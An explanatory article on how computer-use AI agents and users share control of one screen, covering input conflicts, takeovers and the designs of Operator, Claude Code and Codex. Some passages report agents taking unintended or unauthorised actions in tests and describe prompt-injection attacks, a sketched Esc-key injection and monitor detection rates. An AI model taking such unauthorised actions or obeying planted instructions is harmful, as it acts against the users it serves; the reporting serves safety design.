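# How a User and an AI Agent Can Share Control of the Same Interface

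## How a person and an agent come to use one screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The user gives it a goal in plain language, such as filling in a form or proposing meeting dates by email, and the agent works through the application's own buttons and menus. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 such agents and found the field moving from reading the text behind a page towards looking at pictures of the screen. Some agents also read the accessibility tree, the list of buttons, fields and labels that an application exposes to screen readers.

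AI agents have quickly become competent at using computers. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of four leading 2026 models give success rates between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a real Linux desktop, against a human reference score of 72.4%. But agents are still slow. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor with longer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting needed about fifteen minutes a task. Most people will not sit idle that long. They will answer a message, or notice a mistake and reach for the mouse. The user and the agent are then operating the same machine, and the system needs a rule for whose input takes priority and what happens to the click the agent was about to make.

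### Looking, deciding, acting, looking again

The AI model chooses the actions, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, captures the screen, carries out those actions and enforces any limits the developer has set. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes how they work together. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns clicks, typing or scrolling. The harness performs these actions and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Google documents the same cycle for its Gemini models and lists form filling among the uses.

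The agent cannot see the screen between screenshots, and each gap lasts seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit this delay, reports a mean of 6.51 seconds between looking at the screen and acting, measured over ten OSWorld tasks. That is a small sample, and the delay varies a good deal between systems. In a run of the open-weight agent it introduced, *UI-Mate* (2026) reports a median step of 3.0 seconds, of which the model call took 2.1. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 rounds of action per OSWorld task, or roughly fifteen seconds a round.

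Model calls take up most of that time, and they tend to get slower as a task proceeds. With the agents that *OSWorld-Human* (2025) covers, each request included the history of all earlier steps, so later calls had longer prompts and took longer. The harness adds a wait because an application needs a moment to respond to a click. Ordinary set-ups take two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, and most of that is a fixed sleep. Google's sample code waits for the page to load and then sleeps one more second.

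Cutting the sleep before each screenshot does not help much. Aggarwal and colleagues built a harness that returned a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action, and Astra's average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog and received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared. It asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

Batching lengthens the blind period further. A model can return several actions at once, and OpenAI's guide has the harness run all of them in order before it takes the next screenshot. Astra at low effort sent about three actions per round. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per response at its highest effort setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task time rose from 127 seconds to 183. The time saved gives developers a good reason to batch, but the last click in a batch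 is based on a screenshot taken before the first.

### One pointer, one keyboard, one focus

This would matter little if the agent had its own computer. OpenAI and Google both advise developers to run the agent in an isolated browser or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). But the user's open documents and logged-in accounts are on the user's own desktop, where the user and the agent normally share one pointer, one keyboard and one input focus (the window or field that currently receives typing).

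In Windows, the window with the keyboard focus gets every keystroke until the focus moves to another window, according to Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview*. Microsoft's reference page for moving the pointer from a program, *SetCursorPos function (winuser.h)*, includes the warning "The cursor is a shared resource."

On Windows, an agent can generate clicks and keystrokes with a function called SendInput. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* explains that these events go into the same stream as the user's own. Keys that the user is already holding down may interfere with them. For example, if the user is holding Ctrl when the agent types a word containing the letter W, the browser may read Ctrl+W and close the tab.

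A programmer once asked Microsoft how to give several applications focus at the same time, each with its own user. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) explains that SendInput feeds input into the same mechanism that the mouse and keyboard drivers use, and that higher layers of the system decide where the input goes. Changing how a program calls SendInput therefore cannot change the focus rules. Agents that work beside the user, such as recent Mac products that give the agent a separate cursor, have to reach the application another way.

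### Four kinds of conflict

The user and the agent can both try to move the pointer at the same time. If the user is dragging a file towards a folder when the harness sends the pointer to a button on the far side of the screen, the file can drop somewhere along the way. On Windows, events that a program sends in a single SendInput call stay together, so the user's movements cannot come between the press and release of a click sent that way. They can still interrupt a drag that the harness sends over several calls.

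When a user and an agent share a screen, keystrokes can land in the wrong window. Suppose the agent clicks the Amount field of a form and prepares to type "184.50". If the user then switches to a chat window to answer a colleague, the agent's text goes to the colleague. The agent can also interrupt the user. If its click brings the browser forward while the user is typing a password in another program, the rest of the password goes into the browser.

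An agent that types in the wrong field can delete text as well as misplace it. To enter text, Google's sample code clicks the given position, selects everything in the field, deletes it and types the new value. If the model supplies no position, the code skips the click and clears whichever field has focus on that page. A user who was adding a remark in the Notes box would lose it.

**An action can arrive after the screen has changed.** Such an action is called stale, because it was right for the screen the agent saw but is wrong for the current one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a colour-matching game. The agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The click would have landed on orange if the paper's monitoring software had not discarded it. A user can also move the agent's target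 by scrolling the page or by closing a banner, which shifts everything below it up.

**The agent mistakes the user's change for its own.** Suppose the agent has entered a taxi fare as 48 and the user corrects it to 84. The next screenshot shows 84 but not who typed it, and unless the harness adds a note, the model's history contains only its own actions and the screens that followed them. The model may treat 84 as its own typing error and change it back. It may also mistake a figure the user is still typing for a finished entry. Of the four conflicts, this is the only one that better timing cannot prevent, because the user may have made the correction minutes before the agent next looks at that part of the form.

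### Yielding, pausing and trading control

A **takeover** happens when the user starts operating an interface the agent was operating, and a **handback** happens when the user later returns control to the agent. Some takeovers are planned. For example, OpenAI's guide tells developers to require the user to take over for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's security warning. In other cases, the user starts using the mouse without warning.

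An agent **yields** when it gives control to the user and does not act until the user gives it back. It **pauses** when it only stops acting and keeps the task and plan ready. The application in *UI-Mate* lets users pause, resume or stop a run and send a message for the next step. A user might pause an agent just to read what it has written, without wanting to operate anything. An agent **defers** when it holds back an action until the user has finished what they are doing. This can take only a second, and the user may never notice it.

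Two further terms are much older than computer-use agents. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan was working on supervisory control, in which a person assigns a task to a machine and then monitors it instead of steering every movement. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished **shared control**, in which human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from **traded control**, in which they work on it at different times.

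*Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes two ways to divide control between a person and software. In its experiments, a camera on the end of a robot arm had to follow a target. In the shared mode, the operator's joystick commanded motion in some directions and the tracking software commanded it in others, so neither could cancel the other's commands. In the traded mode, control passed from one to the other.

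A mouse pointer has no spare direction of movement for a second party to control. If a person and an agent both move it at once, the result is a click that neither intended, so on an ordinary desktop they have to take turns with the pointer and keyboard. They can share the larger job, with the user checking receipts in one window while the agent enters amounts in another, but they still have to take turns with the pointer and the focus unless the agent can operate its window in the background.

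Trading control creates its own problem, which roboticists encountered early. Whoever takes a task back needs to know its current state, but the machine's information dates from before the person changed anything.

### What a rule has to settle

Any rule for these encounters, whether a designer wrote it down or it simply fell out of the code, answers five questions.

1. What counts as human input? A deliberate click on a Stop button surely does. A nudge of the mouse from a knock on the desk is less clear, and so is typing in a window that has nothing to do with the agent's task. There is a technical side too. A diagram by Microsoft (2014) has simulated events entering the same queue as events from physical devices, so a harness that watches for mouse movement must avoid mistaking its own for the user's.
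2. What happens to the action under way? The harness may be halfway through typing a field, or have two clicks left in a batch, or be waiting for a model call to return. It can finish, stop where it is, or throw the result away.
3. Who may act next? The user's input may lock the agent out of the whole computer or only out of one window. In some designs the user is the one locked out.
4. How does control return? The user might press a button or send a message. The agent might also resume by itself after a few seconds of quiet, in which case somebody has to choose the number of seconds.
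5. How does each side know who has control? The *UI-Mate* application marks the display that the agent is controlling and highlights its actions. It also keeps its own windows out of the screenshots, so whatever those windows tell the user does not reach the model through the picture. The model learns of a takeover only if the harness tells it or if it works the matter out from what has changed.

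### The expense form

All five questions apply to one small case. An agent has filled in every field of an expense form in the browser on the user's own desktop, and only the Submit button is left to click.

At second 0 the harness takes a screenshot and the model starts working out the next step. At second 4 the user moves the mouse or starts typing in another window. At second 6 the agent is due to click Submit where the button was at second 0. The six-second gap is close to the 6.51 seconds in the OSWorld measurement.

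Under OpenAI's guide, an agent should ask for confirmation immediately before submitting something on the user's behalf, so suppose the user has already said yes. That approval covered the form as it then stood, but it does not explain the movement at second 4. The user may have spotted a wrong amount and be reaching for the mouse to stop the submission, or may just want to look at the calendar. The first few centimetres of movement look the same in both cases.

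In the typing version, a click at the old position hits the other window if that window covers the Submit button. If the button is still visible, the click can submit the form. On Windows, it can also bring the browser to the front and move the input focus there, so the rest of the user's sentence goes to the expense page. The harness can detect that the user is active during the two seconds between their first input and the click, but the model is still working from the screenshot taken at second 0.

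## Handing over a separate browser: OpenAI's Operator

The simplest way to keep a user and an agent from moving the same pointer at once is to give the agent its own browser. OpenAI did this with Operator, which it released to Pro subscribers in the United States in January 2025. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, but several of Operator's rules for passing control between user and agent are still in use.

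Operator's browser was a copy of Chrome that OpenAI hosted in the cloud and users reached through a website, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the launch. The user typed a request, such as a grocery order, and the agent's clicks and keystrokes went to the remote machine. Meanwhile, the user could write an email on their own computer, and neither could take the input focus from the other. The agent had to stop for the user to operate the remote browser, so this is a plain case of traded control.

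A separate browser does not prevent stale actions, and after the user hands the browser back, the agent can still mistake the user's changes for its own.

### Takeovers and confirmations

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take over the remote browser at any point. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask the user to take over when a site required a login, payment details or a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The agent could also hand over control when it got stuck. Willison noted that OpenAI's team used the "take control" option in the launch demonstration to enter credit card details and complete a purchase.

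With an explicit takeover option, the system does not have to guess what a mouse movement means. But a user who realizes while working in another window that an amount is wrong must return to Operator's page to take over, and the agent normally keeps working until they do. OpenAI did not explain in its launch post or the accompanying safety report what happened to a click the agent had sent but the browser had not yet carried out when the user took control.

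A confirmation is a smaller interruption, because the user only answers a question and doesn't operate the remote browser. The agent was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked the agent to delete all emails under a certain label. The agent selected the emails and then asked whether to proceed. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and stock trades.

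### What suspended the agent in watch mode

Confirmations only help when the model identifies a step as important. On websites where almost any step could do damage, such as email and financial services, OpenAI required the user to supervise, which it called watch mode. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. The user could resume after returning.

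The "page" is presumably the one where the user watched the agent. OpenAI worded the rule more clearly for Operator's successor, which paused when the user left the conversation in ChatGPT.

This rule stops the agent when the user is absent, unlike a takeover rule, which responds to the user's presence. Absence is hard to measure, and OpenAI did not publish how long a user had to be idle or what counted as activity. If Operator relied on mouse and keyboard input, it would have counted a user who followed every step without touching either as inactive, and a user who occasionally moved the mouse while watching television as active.

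Operator also paused automatically when a separate OpenAI model, which monitored the screen, detected a possible prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page or email to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. In OpenAI's test, the monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

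If the form in the expense-form example were open in Operator's remote browser, the agent would click Submit at second 6 even if the user was active elsewhere. It would not do so if the expense site was under watch mode and switching to another window counted as leaving the page.

### How often the agent made mistakes, and how often it asked

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

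- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases it wrongly removed email labels in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

The rate of five serious errors in 100 prompts is only a rough guide because the sample is small. The errors do show why OpenAI wanted a check before the final step, since a user who read the draft email could have caught the wrong recipient.

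OpenAI then tested the trained model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it seems to assume that users notice the error when asked to confirm. A user who approves an email without rereading the address would miss a wrong one, and OpenAI did not describe a test of how often real users caught mistakes. It also gave no figure for unnecessary confirmation requests, although Willison found that the launch version asked for confirmation frequently.

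In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model, o3, with extra training on when to ask and when to refuse. The overall rate of asking before acting hardly changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 90.8% for the original Operator, 92.1% for the o3 version and 91.0% for the product that replaced them. OpenAI considers the last figure too low because many of the failures counted were errors in the evaluation. The replacement did much better on the most serious actions, asking before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (on shared documents, for example) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

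### Which rules OpenAI kept

In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which added a terminal and research tools to the remote browser and kept takeovers, confirmations and watch mode. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run, though OpenAI said it might revisit this rule. OpenAI also used a version of the rule in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that the agent paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

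Both products are no longer available. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and it directs former users of ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work runs on a separate computer, as Operator's did, and is the closest thing to Operator that OpenAI now offers.

Two of Operator's rules still apply in ChatGPT's cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, and it asks the user to take over when it gets stuck. A user who wants control can also request a link to the browser.

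Logins work differently because the user fills in a form without taking control of the browser. The cloud browser could not sign in to websites when OpenAI first released it in the summer of 2026, so a task that reached a login page stopped there. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that this had changed. ChatGPT now pauses at a login page, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the form appears. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, and the model does not see them.

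Watch mode, which in 2025 stopped the agent on a sensitive site when the user left, seems to have disappeared by 2026. OpenAI does not list it among the cloud browser's safeguards, and a task can continue after the user closes their computer or turns off their phone. The example tasks include signing in to a utility account and updating records in accounting software. The agent pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

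Confirmations therefore matter more. OpenAI still trains its models to be careful, but it now also includes a written confirmation policy in their instructions, which it can update without training a new model. On OpenAI's tests of confirmations during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The last figure is close to Operator's, though the tests may differ.

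OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of the written policy. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, on tasks made deliberately tricky with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy made much less difference to the newer model, which still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases with the policy in place. Because the tasks were designed to be difficult, these rates do not predict how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

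### Should the agent see what the user does during a takeover?

While a user had control of Operator's browser, Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says Operator's successor keeps this rule because the model does not need passwords and it is safer if the model never sees them.

OpenAI's tests support the second half of that argument. The company attacked ChatGPT agent with prompt injections that tried to extract data already in the conversation, and the model resisted only 78% of them. A password in a screenshot would be that sort of data. The figure excludes the protection of the monitors around the model, and newer models are harder to trick. In a test on 1,810 attacks by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for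 GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 8.5% is high enough to justify keeping passwords out of the model's history.

Hiding the password from the agent does not protect the account, because the site stays logged in after the user returns control and the agent can do anything there that its other rules allow.

A private takeover also leaves a gap in the agent's knowledge. This hardly matters after a login, because the next screenshot shows the account page, but it matters a good deal when the user took over to correct something. Suppose the user changes the delivery address on the second page of a checkout and hands back control on the fourth. The next screenshot may not show an address, and the agent's history still contains the old one, so the agent might confirm the wrong address in its final summary. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the discontinued product, the agent tried to continue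 from its earlier place in the task after a takeover, and sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user again. Researchers have since built benchmarks to measure how well agents cope with changes like this.

Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop its user can take over, does the opposite. According to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*, the system logs every click, drag, scroll and keystroke the user makes during a takeover in the same format as the agent's own actions, and captures the screen before and after each one. In the checkout example, the log would contain the click on the address field and the new address. A user can also demonstrate a procedure, such as finding an invoice in an unfamiliar supplier portal, and then ask the agent to repeat it. Bytebot presents this as a way to teach the agent but gives no measurements of how well it learns.

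The drawback is that a password typed during a takeover also goes into the log. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they do not want in the screenshots. For logins, it offers a separate Desktop tab, outside any task, where it records nothing. That works if the user knows beforehand which accounts the agent will need. If a login page appears halfway through a task, the user must either leave the task or let the system record the password.

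For a login, Operator's rule is clearly better, since the agent needs only the result. Bytebot's is better for corrections and demonstrations, where the agent needs to know the steps. One product can use both rules. OpenAI's newer sign-in form partly does this, because it hides the credentials without requiring a private takeover of the whole browser. A system could also record that the user had edited the address field without recording the text.

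### How the agent learns that the user has finished

An agent that has given up control needs a signal before it can resume, and the most direct signal is a button. In Bytebot, users click a button to release control, and the agent continues from the current state of the screen. If they close the task view without releasing control, the task stays stuck in takeover mode.

Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* documents a more elaborate version for Browser Run, a service developers use to run automated browsers. When a script reaches a step it cannot do, it sends a handoff command with instructions for a person and shares a link to the live browser. The person attempts the step and selects "Done" or "Failed". The service then notifies the script, which resumes with a record of whether the step succeeded.

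The developer can set a time limit of up to 30 minutes, after which the script gets a notification even if nobody has responded. Without a limit, the script waits indefinitely. In Cloudflare's sample code, the script waits ten minutes but the link to the browser expires after five, so a link first opened in the seventh minute would presumably not work, even though the script was still waiting.

A script can also check the page to detect when the user has finished. In Cloudflare's example, the user logs in to GitHub. Every GitHub page contains a hidden tag for the logged-in user's name, which is empty until someone signs in. The script checks the tag repeatedly and continues once it contains a name, so the user does not have to remember to press anything.

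But the tag shows only that the login succeeded, and the user may still be working. In the sample code, the script moves the browser to another page as soon as it detects the login, so a user who had stayed to change a security setting would lose the page they were working on. Checking the page suits a step with one foreseeable result but not open-ended corrections, where a developer cannot know in advance what the finished page will look like.

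Users can explain things in a written message that a button or a page check can't convey. One of Cloudflare's suggested instructions is to give a reason when selecting "Failed", and Bytebot advises users to explain in the chat what they are doing and why, even though it already records every click. Messages matter even more after a private takeover. In the checkout example, "I changed the delivery address" would be enough to stop the agent from relying on the old one, and the user would not have to let the system record anything else.

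## Locking the user's own screen: Claude Code and Codex

Operator's clicks could not collide with the user's because they happened on another machine. But an agent working on another machine can't operate a program that exists only on the user's computer, such as a design tool or an application the user is still writing. Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can operate such programs on the user's real desktop. Anthropic introduced this on the Mac in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*. Claude first looks for a direct connection to the service, then for a terminal command, then for its Chrome extension, and clicks on the screen only if none of these fits the job.

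Claude Code and Codex use the word "lock" for different things. Claude Code's lock is a marker that keeps other Claude sessions from using the screen, and it does not restrict the user. In Codex's "locked use", the lock is the Mac's ordinary lock screen, which asks for a password.

### How Claude Code takes over the screen

Programmers often run Claude Code in a terminal, a window for typing commands. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (command-line interface) explains the rules for this version. The first time Claude needs an application, a prompt in the terminal shows its name and how many other applications Claude will hide. The user can allow access for the session or deny it. Even with access, Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not click or type in them, and it can click but not type in terminals and code editors. It gets full control of most other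 applications.

A session claims the lock with its first action on the screen. If a second session then tries to use the computer, it gets an error that names the first session. Some such rule is necessary because programmers often run several sessions at once, and on a single desktop one session's click could close a menu that another had just opened.

The session keeps the lock until it exits, even if it finished its task long ago. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic described the lock as held while computer use was "active" and told blocked users to finish or exit the other session. It now tells them to exit it. Anthropic gives no reason for holding the lock so long. One may be that users tend to follow up with requests like "now try it in a smaller window", and the application is then still as Claude left it. However, a forgotten session in another tab blocks all the others.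 A crashed session doesn't, because Claude Code frees the lock when it detects that the process is gone.

**Hidden applications.** When Claude starts controlling the screen, it hides every visible application the user has not approved. This makes it less likely that a misplaced click lands in another application or that a screenshot captures an unrelated chat or email. The applications also disappear from the user's view until Claude restores them at the end of its turn, which is the work it does in response to one message. In the desktop app, users can turn off automatic restoring.

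The terminal stays visible so the user can follow what Claude is doing, but Claude Code leaves it out of the screenshots. Otherwise the model would see its own earlier output and any prompts in the session, and might treat them as part of the task. If a screenshot shows a button that the terminal covers on the actual screen, a click on it could hit the terminal instead. Anthropic does not explain how Claude Code deals with this, so a careful user would move the terminal to a corner.

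**Notifications.** The first time Claude uses the computer in a turn, macOS shows "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop." A second notification appears when Claude is done. In between, the only signs that the agent is working are the terminal and the missing windows. A user who returns partway through a long turn may have missed the only notification that mentions the stop key.

Pressing Esc in any application immediately aborts Claude's current action, brings back the hidden applications and returns control to the user. Pressing Ctrl+C in the terminal also stops Claude. In both cases the session keeps the lock, so no other Claude session can take control while the user looks at what went wrong.

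Claude Code also consumes the Esc key press, so the application on the screen never receives it. Anthropic says a prompt injection could otherwise use Esc to dismiss dialogs. It does not describe the attack, but a plausible version starts with a document that tells Claude to press Esc while a security warning is open. Esc would close or cancel most dialogs, but if Claude Code catches every press, including the agent's own, the warning stays open. This also keeps users from accidentally closing a dialog when they press Esc to stop the agent.

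But the user can't use Esc for anything else while Claude is working. In the text editor Vim, for example, people often press Esc to end text entry. A programmer with Vim open in a second terminal pane could accidentally stop Claude every few seconds, and Vim wouldn't receive the keypress.

### If the user moves the mouse without pressing Esc

Anthropic describes two ways to stop Claude from the keyboard but doesn't mention the mouse or explain what happens when the user types in the application Claude is operating. The simplest reading is that Claude keeps working. If so, Claude could click into another field while the user is correcting a wrong figure.

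Hiding the other applications makes some collisions less likely because the user has fewer windows to type in. But the terminal stays visible, and the user writes to Claude there. Suppose the user is halfway through typing "wait, the second amount is wrong" when Claude clicks in the expense program. If that click brings the program forward, as a click normally does, the remaining words go into the form.

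It is also unclear what happens to a partly finished action when the user presses Esc. If Claude is halfway through typing a file name, the first half presumably stays in the field. Anthropic does not say whether, when the model continues, it has information about how far it got.

In the desktop app, the user can correct Claude without interrupting it. According to Anthropic's reference page for the app, the stop button interrupts Claude immediately, but if the user types a correction into the message box, Claude finishes the running action, reads the message and adjusts its next step. This works well for corrections like "use the other template". It is the wrong choice when the running action is the mistake, because Claude would read a correction sent during a click on Submit only after submitting the form.

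Bug reports about Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, describe how typing gets misdirected in practice. In *Composer hijacks focus*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the agent had twice taken the input focus to ask for confirmation just as they pressed Enter in the terminal. The keypress could then approve an action the user had not read. In another thread, *An agent finishing shouldn't silently change active window*, a user was writing to one agent when another finished its work, and the window switched to the finished agent mid-sentence. The user worried about sending half a command to the wrong agent. Cursor's staff called this a known bug and had fixed some cases, but they could still reproduce it when Gabe complained about it again in *Please Stop Changing Focus on Agent Complete*.

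These few complaints about one product don't show how often the problem occurs. In these cases the editor's own windows took the focus, and no agent was clicking on the desktop. They are still relevant to Claude Code, because its prompt for access to a new application appears in the terminal, where the user may well be typing. The first Cursor user pressed Enter before noticing that the focus had moved, so a stop key would not have helped. A confirmation prompt would have helped if it had left the focus alone or ignored the keyboard for its first second.

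Cursor's agents can also operate a desktop directly, and the rules for the Mac have the same gap. *Computer use and desktop sharing* describes the agent clicking and typing in the signed-in Mac session but states no rule for a person using the machine at the same time. Cursor mostly describes computers set aside for agents, where simultaneous use may be rare. On Linux, people share a separate desktop that belongs to the agent. The machine's owner decides whether they may only watch or also control the mouse and keyboard, and a filter on the machine enforces that choice.

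Anthropic has since made the question less pressing on newer Macs. Claude became able to work in background windows in early September 2026, according to *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, 2026). Background operation is now the default on macOS 15 or later, although Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, also has a "Full control" setting that lets Claude take over the screen (Anthropic, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*). The older arrangement remains under that setting and on Windows, where Anthropic documents no background operation. The instructions for the terminal version also still describe the older arrangement.

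### Codex on Windows

Codex also needs the user's desktop on Windows. OpenAI added computer use there on 29 May 2026, and its *Changelog* describes Codex as seeing, clicking and typing "in the foreground while it works". The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* says users should expect Codex to move the pointer, and that it cannot work in the background while they keep using the same Windows session. On a Mac, Codex can work in the background. In August 2026, the guide *Codex Computer Use and the In-App Browser in Practice* still advised Windows users to pause their other work until Codex had finished.

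The restriction fits with how SendInput works on Windows, where the program and the user share a single input stream and focus. It means that the user cannot use the computer during the task.

OpenAI's answer was to let the user supervise from another device. The same release connected Windows machines to the ChatGPT phone app. Business Standard's *Now, you can run Codex on Windows from ChatGPT mobile app* explains that users can start tasks, watch their progress, approve actions and send new instructions from a phone or from a Mac running Codex. This suits someone leaving the desk, but a user who wants to keep working needs a second computer.

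In safety advice written when Codex could operate only Macs, OpenAI tells users that they can stop the task or take over the computer at any time, but doesn't say whether moving the mouse counts as taking over. It also advises them to cancel the task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window. That works only if someone is watching, and a person following on a phone sees the wrong window only after the next screenshot arrives.

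### Working behind a locked screen

A Mac normally locks itself when nobody has used it for a while, which would stop Codex from operating the applications on it. On 21 May 2026, OpenAI announced locked use, which lets people send tasks from their phones to a Mac with its screen off. OpenAI deliberately limited the feature, and the user has to turn it on.

When the user enables this feature, Codex installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking the Mac. The user can then start a task from a connected device after the screen has locked. When the task needs an application, Codex requests an unlock, and the software checks that the request belongs to an active task that uses the computer. The permission lasts a short time, covers only that attempt, and doesn't work for other programs. If the check fails, Codex leaves the Mac locked and asks the user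 to unlock it by hand.

While the desktop is unlocked, Codex covers every display and blocks local use, so a person in the room cannot read the owner's email while the agent works. A picture OpenAI published with the announcement shows the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click to unlock, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

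If Codex detects input from the local keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. The owner can do this by typing a password, as when waking a sleeping computer, but a stranger can't get past the password screen.

Codex's relocking rule treats the person at the keyboard as unknown, whereas Claude Code is designed on the assumption that this person gave it the task, so it offers them a convenient way to interrupt. During locked use, the person who gave Codex the task is probably in another building. Behind the covered screen, Codex has a session open with the owner's files and logged-in accounts, and whoever touches the mouse may have no right to them. Relocking closes the session without Codex having to identify that person.

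After pressing Esc, a Claude Code user can return control to the agent by sending another message, but after someone touches a locked Mac, a person with the password has to come to the machine.

### A stop key or any input?

A dedicated stop key only works if the user presses it in time. People who see the pointer heading for the wrong button are likely to grab the mouse instead, and Claude Code is not guaranteed to react to that. They may also have forgotten the key, or not find it before the agent clicks. Treating any input as a stop avoids these problems but causes needless stops, such as when a cat steps on the keyboard or a cleaner bumps the desk.

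Which rule is better depends on how likely a touch is to mean "stop" and on what each error costs. Call the probability *p*, the cost of ignoring a real request to stop *M*, and the cost of a needless stop *F*. Stopping is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

Suppose it takes 30 minutes to withdraw a wrong expense claim and one minute to restart an agent that stopped for no reason. The agent should then stop at every touch if more than 1 in 31 touches, or about 3%, are attempts to stop it.

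That seems to favour the any-input rule, but a person at the same desk touches the computer for many other reasons. A Claude Code user scrolls the terminal to follow the work and types messages to the agent there. If only one touch in a hundred is meant as a stop, a dedicated key works better. The location of the touch could show whether the user wants to stop the agent. Scrolling in the terminal hardly ever means "stop", while a click in the program Claude is operating very often does. Claude Code could easily use this difference because it has already hidden most other windows. Cars use force to distinguish a light touch on the wheel from a firm one, but an ordinary mouse cannot measure force.

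In locked use, Codex is justified in stopping at any touch, even the cat's, because OpenAI is guarding against a stranger at an open session with the owner's email and files. That would be far worse than losing half an hour. If the mistake wasted only 30 minutes, the same calculation would favor ignoring nearly every touch. When the owner is away for the evening and cannot unlock the Mac for five hours, a needless stop wastes 300 minutes, which would raise the threshold to 300/330, or about 91%. The drawback of stopping is that anyone who brushes against the keyboard can end the evening's work, and the owner cannot restart it from a phone.

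In the expense-form example, Claude Code would presumably click Submit at second 6 unless the user pressed Esc or Ctrl+C first, whereas Codex in locked use would relock the Mac at second 4, before the click. The form would have to be in a desktop program for Claude Code to submit it, because Claude is allowed to view browsers but not control them when it works through the screen.

Relocking the Mac may protect the form only until the owner logs back in. OpenAI says automatic unlocking pauses but does not say that the task pauses, or what the task does after the owner logs in. Codex can work in the background on an unlocked Mac, so an owner who logs in to check the amounts may give it the access it needs to submit the form. Stopping the task from the phone first would be safer.

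## Working in background windows: Codex, Claude and Gemini on the Mac

A user has to wait while an agent uses the real pointer. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex for the Mac that can work in the background, acting on a window without moving the user's pointer or bringing that window to the front. Bridge's *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, by the developer of a similar agent, describes seeing the user's pointer and a separate floating pointer for Codex on the same screen.

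The technique came from Sky, a Mac app that OpenAI had bought along with its team. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes a day with the new Codex, by a reviewer who had tested Sky a year earlier. Codex read through a social media app, a news reader and Slack, then wrote a summary while the reviewer answered email. Another task, creating and testing automations in Apple's Shortcuts app, was still running after six hours, longer than most people would give up their computer.

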